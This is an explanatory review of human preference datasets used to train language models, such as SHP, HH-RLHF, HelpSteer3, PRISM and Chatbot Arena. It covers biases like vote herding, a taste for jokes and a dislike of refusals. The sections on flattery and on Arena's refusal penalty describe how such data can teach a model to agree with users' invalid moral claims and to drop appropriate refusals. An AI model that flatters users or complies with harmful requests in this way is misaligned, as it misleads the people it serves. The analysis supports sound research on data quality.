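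If an early downvote cut reply B's score by the average of 37%, the score would end at about 55 instead of 87. B would still score higher than A, which has 41, but the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.3, and ComPRed's filter would drop the pair. One person's early vote can determine whether a pair enters the dataset. SHP's rule that the winner must be the later reply corrects for exposure time but not for the influence of early votes.

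SHP's creators acknowledge that the labels might have been different if users had voted independently. They also say it is unclear whether a high score shifts a user's preference temporarily or permanently. Voters may not notice the influence. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

This bias is mostly absent from annotator data. HelpSteer3's annotators work independently, and PRISM's participants judge answers in their own conversations. Arena visitors also compare two answers without seeing a running score.

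### Popularity and accuracy

A voter can easily see whether a reply is clear and confident, but checking whether it is true takes effort. According to SHP's documentation, the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one, and most replies cite no sources. Movva and colleagues found that a definitive answer without qualifications gains 8 percentage points on Reddit. This preference is fine when the answer is simple, but it can reward someone who diagnoses floppy seedlings without asking how much light they get.

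Annotators have a similar weakness. In HH-RLHF, an answer loses 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. In PRISM, where people discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, an answer loses 8 points for asserting a definitive opinion, but 14 for declining to express any opinion. HelpSteer3's annotators are better able to judge accuracy because the instructions encourage them to check claims online, and those who judge science and code need relevant qualifications or experience.

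However, forum votes don't necessarily make a model less truthful. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets, including two from forums, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores, and the averages also include reasoning.

| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Factual knowledge | Coding | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
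|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.6 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 55.7 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer, first version | 9,270 | 60.3 | 55.2 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
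| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 55.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Both forum datasets raised truthfulness, and Stack Exchange did so more than HH-RLHF. Factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset, which suggests that preference training changes how a model answers much more than what it knows. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated machine-written answers on several separate qualities. These results are for one model from 2024, and a stronger model may gain less from any of the datasets.

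### Moderators and local norms

A pair provides evidence of a preference only about qualities that differ between its two answers. Moderators delete many abusive or off-topic replies before dataset builders can collect them, and SHP's creators chose well-moderated subreddits. SHP therefore has few pairs in which a harmless reply is preferred to a harmful one. Its creators advise against using it to reduce harm and recommend the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF instead. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, safety fell slightly after training on SHP-2 and rose slightly after training on HH-RLHF.

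Votes also follow norms specific to each community. On r/RoastMe, people ask strangers to insult them, and PrefPalette gives directness and sarcasm its highest average weights there. A reply preferred there would be cruel almost anywhere else. Li, Sclar and colleagues, who developed PrefPalette, warn that upvotes can indicate local popularity instead of what is desirable more generally. Adding the subreddit's name to the prompt, as in ComPO, at least identifies the community whose norms apply.

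Annotators also follow norms, but these are written guidelines set by the buyer of the data. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators should penalize answers in the wrong language and check whether code has enough comments. A builder can read these rules and change them for the next batch, which is impossible for the norms behind votes that forum users have already cast.

### Jokes, informality and criticism

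Movva and colleagues found that even in SHP's advice-oriented subreddits, a reply's chance of winning rises by 7 points if it uses informal language, by 10 if it offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, and by 3 if it offers a witty one-liner instead of advice. Reddit voters also favour replies that are critical and emphasize harms, while Community Alignment's annotators tend to reject them. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and in Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, which PRISM's participants dislike more than any other feature in the comparison.

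Reddit readers may upvote jokes that they would not want from a chatbot. Someone reading a thread can laugh at one reply and get advice from another, so they can upvote the joke without missing the advice. A chatbot user usually gets one answer, so a joke would take the place of the advice.

The annotators' choices may not reflect their real tastes either. Li, Sclar and colleagues argue that people who know they are giving an opinion tend to choose what looks respectable. In their example, an annotator judging answers to someone who wants to watch something relaxing prefers the one recommending *Planet Earth* to the one recommending *Love Island*, though *Love Island* would be more fun. They cite general research on surveys, not a test on annotators. The taste for informality in Arena fits their argument, since visitors there choose for themselves. But some visitors come to play with the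 models, which would also make them more open to jokes.

Opposite preferences about jokes can cancel out when a builder combines datasets, just as they can when a builder pools votes from two communities that disagree.

### Forum replies and a model's own answers

Except for a small share written by chatbots, forum replies come from people, who mention their own gardens, respond to other replies and make typing errors. A language model's answers differ from one another in other ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recommends collecting preferences about answers generated by the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies. He adds that the need for this is not well documented.

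In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from r/AskAcademia in SHP-2 and measured how often the preferred reply had more of a given quality. Their score runs from −1, if the preferred reply always has less of it, to 1, if it always has more. The strongest factors were whether the reply answered the main question, at 0.25, and how much additional helpful information it gave, at 0.19. They then asked language models to write answers that would deserve each rating from 1 to 5. The answers written for high ratings differed from those written for low ratings mainly in length and number of facts, and these differences were much more consistent than those in the forum pairs.

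Many forum pairs may therefore teach a model to avoid mistakes it rarely makes. Reply C loses to B because it doesn't answer the question, but a current chatbot would almost always offer some advice about the seedlings. Its users need it to pick the better of two sound answers when one might be too long or explain the wrong thing.

Ivison and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since half a million pairs from SHP-2 raised the average score by only 0.1 points. They also compared DPO with the older method, in which forum replies train only the reward model and the language model is trained on its own answers. With about 61,000 Stack Exchange pairs, DPO lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 42.4, while the older method raised it to 46.4. But the older method also scored 6.6 points higher than DPO on coding when both used Nectar, a dataset of machine-written answers, so this experiment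 doesn't isolate the effect of imitating forum prose, though the mismatch probably matters.

Public annotator datasets have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their answers look more like a chatbot's than forum replies do, but they come from older models, not the model being trained. Models from 2022 wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, and models available in August 2024 wrote those in HelpSteer3. A builder training a newer model can avoid the problem only by collecting new comparisons of that model's own answers.

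### How annotators make their choices

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers marked their choices on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticize HH-RLHF for its weak models, limited quality controls and simple, English-only prompts.

Their own dataset has 40,476 examples, with prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Two of 17 models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators rated the pair from −3 (the first answer was much better) to 3 (the second was much better), explaining each choice in a sentence or two. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions and worked for one of two companies, Scale AI or Translated.

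Wang and colleagues keep only the three ratings that agree most. If those three are more than two points apart, they drop the example because the question may be too subjective. Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The three closest ratings are 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the second answer is labeled as better. The label doesn't show that two of the five people firmly preferred the first answer. Like the twofold score ratio for forum pairs, this procedure makes labels more reliable by removing evidence of minority preferences.

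Removing the outliers also makes the dataset's agreement score look better. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they calculated it after the removal and acknowledge that the filtering contributed to it.

The company that manages the annotators may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators often clearly preferred one answer, giving ratings near −2 or 2, while Translated's more often judged the two answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train people differently, though Translated's annotators also worked on different prompts. Lambert raises a broader concern that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that little is known about how their working conditions affect it.

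### Datasets that record who chose

PRISM's participants rated answers from 1 to 100. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the dataset also records details about them, including age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment, experience with language models, and their own descriptions of themselves and their values. A builder can therefore compare someone's choices with what that person says they want, which is impossible with AlignX's composite readers.

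Community Alignment and PRISM gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM took independent answers from 21 models, and these answers differ a lot in tone and in whether they address the question at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these were similar in style but different in content. Two datasets with the same instructions can therefore measure different preferences.

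Asking for diverse values also had a side effect in Community Alignment: answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After looking at examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that annotators rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize answers that emphasize sustainability even when it is relevant.

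Individual tastes can be hard to find even when the data show who made each choice. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared preference for everyone in Community Alignment, plus a personal adjustment for each of 200 people with at least 50 pairs. The adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Assigning artificial tastes to PRISM's users raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong tastes from the amount of data PRISM has per person.

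Movva and colleagues did find a small effect when they looked at one feature at a time. Most of Community Alignment's annotators favoured bulleted lists over paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by about 1%. The two results are compatible if people differ clearly on a few features, since a method that adjusts for every feature at once could miss those differences in noisy data.

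### What Arena's voters like

Arena's voters typically ask their own questions, so they are closer to real chatbot users than forum readers or hired annotators are. They also strongly prefer visual structure, with headings, lists and bold text raising an answer's chance of winning by 19 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that Arena's votes don't appear to favour polite answers, unlike the choices in PRISM and another annotator dataset.

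The more serious problem is safety. In Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there, even though many of the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. This penalty probably explains why Ivison and colleagues' model lost about 34 points on safety after training on Arena data, while it got better at following instructions.

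Relabeling can correct much of this bias. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which unsafe content had been preferred to a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities didn't noticeably decline.

### Approval of flattery

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Lambert cites the researcher John Schulman's question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person has the most reason to enjoy flattery. In Arena, the same person typically does both. HH-RLHF crowdworkers are asked to judge answers as if they had written the request.

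Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, and how often it agreed less. The last column gives the difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is most likely to be flattery.

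| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is legitimate, because agreeing with a valid factual claim is correct. For such claims, the difference is over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. But Arena's voters also clearly favoured agreement when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter. In Arena, the preference for agreement was about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low, while in HH-RLHF it was much weaker at high stakes.

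Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test forum data. Forums have a structural advantage because most voters did not write the post, so a reply that flatters the poster, such as one telling a gardener that their overwatering is fine, does not flatter them. Reddit users' preference for critical replies also suggests that voters are less inclined to reward such flattery. Voters may still reward replies that flatter the community's own beliefs. A test designed for chatbot conversations would miss this because it measures agreement with the person asking.

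### Size, noise and contrast

Forum datasets are large, but their size may matter less than it seems. Shen, Sharma and Qin's *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, an Arena dataset and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. It mentions SHP but does not test it, so its results apply to forum data only by analogy.

They found that more data from the same source usually improved accuracy on similar pairs but often didn't improve scores on a broader test of reward models, and sometimes lowered them. Ten thousand examples from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much the full set improves results over a random 10% to 25% of it. This would be especially useful for forum data, where many pairs come from the same thread.

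Noise did surprisingly little damage. When Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the labels, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The reason is that random errors make a model less certain without changing which answer it favours. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 30% of labels are reversed at random, the share of labels favouring that answer becomes:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

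When chance decides close forum scores, the better answer still wins overall, though less clearly. Herding, readers who don't vote and a taste for jokes are more worrying because the errors they cause tend to go in one direction. If those errors push the share of pairs that favor the better answer below 50%, the model learns the wrong preference however many pairs it sees.

Shen and colleagues also measured how similar the two answers in each pair were. HH-RLHF had many more near-duplicates than UltraFeedback, which draws on a wider range of models. Training only on pairs with clearly different answers helped their smallest model (350 million parameters) but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Variety in forum replies may therefore be less of an advantage for today's much larger models, except where the replies reflect tastes that machine-written answers don't.

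### Choosing data for a purpose

| Source of bias | Forum votes (SHP, ComPRed) | Annotators' judgements (HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3) | Choices linked to people (PRISM, Community Alignment) | Chat users' votes (Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Reddit users, who tend to be young and male | Paid workers | Recruits from 75 countries or from five | Whoever visits |
| People without a strong opinion | Usually missing | Included, but may answer arbitrarily | Included, but may answer arbitrarily | Often missing |
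| Other people's votes | Visible and influential | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Accuracy | Voters may not check | HelpSteer3 encourages checking; HH-RLHF's workers disliked uncertainty | Many questions have no correct answer | Voters may not check |
| Tone | Jokes and criticism do well | Jokes do badly in HH-RLHF | Informality does badly in PRISM, criticism in Community Alignment | Informality and formatting do well |
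| Agreement with the user | Not tested | Some preference in HH-RLHF | Almost none in Community Alignment | Strong preference on invalid moral claims |
| Harmful requests | Few useful pairs | HH-RLHF favours refusing | PRISM's users dislike evasion | Refusals do badly |
| Similarity to a new model's answers | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Forum votes suit developers who want to know what a particular community favours, or who need many real questions with human replies. For a general assistant, new judgements of the model's own answers are better. For code, science and several languages, HelpSteer3 is the strongest public substitute in the table. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF is more useful for teaching a model when to refuse.

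Research on individual taste needs PRISM or Community Alignment, which record repeated choices by the same person. Arena is the best source of data on what people enjoy in a chatbot, provided the builder first corrects for users' votes against appropriate refusals.

Developers who combine these sources could use ComPO's method and put the dataset's name in the prompt. The model could then learn that Reddit voters favor jokes while HH-RLHF annotators mark them down, instead of averaging the two preferences. Developers would still have to decide which name to use when the model answers real users.
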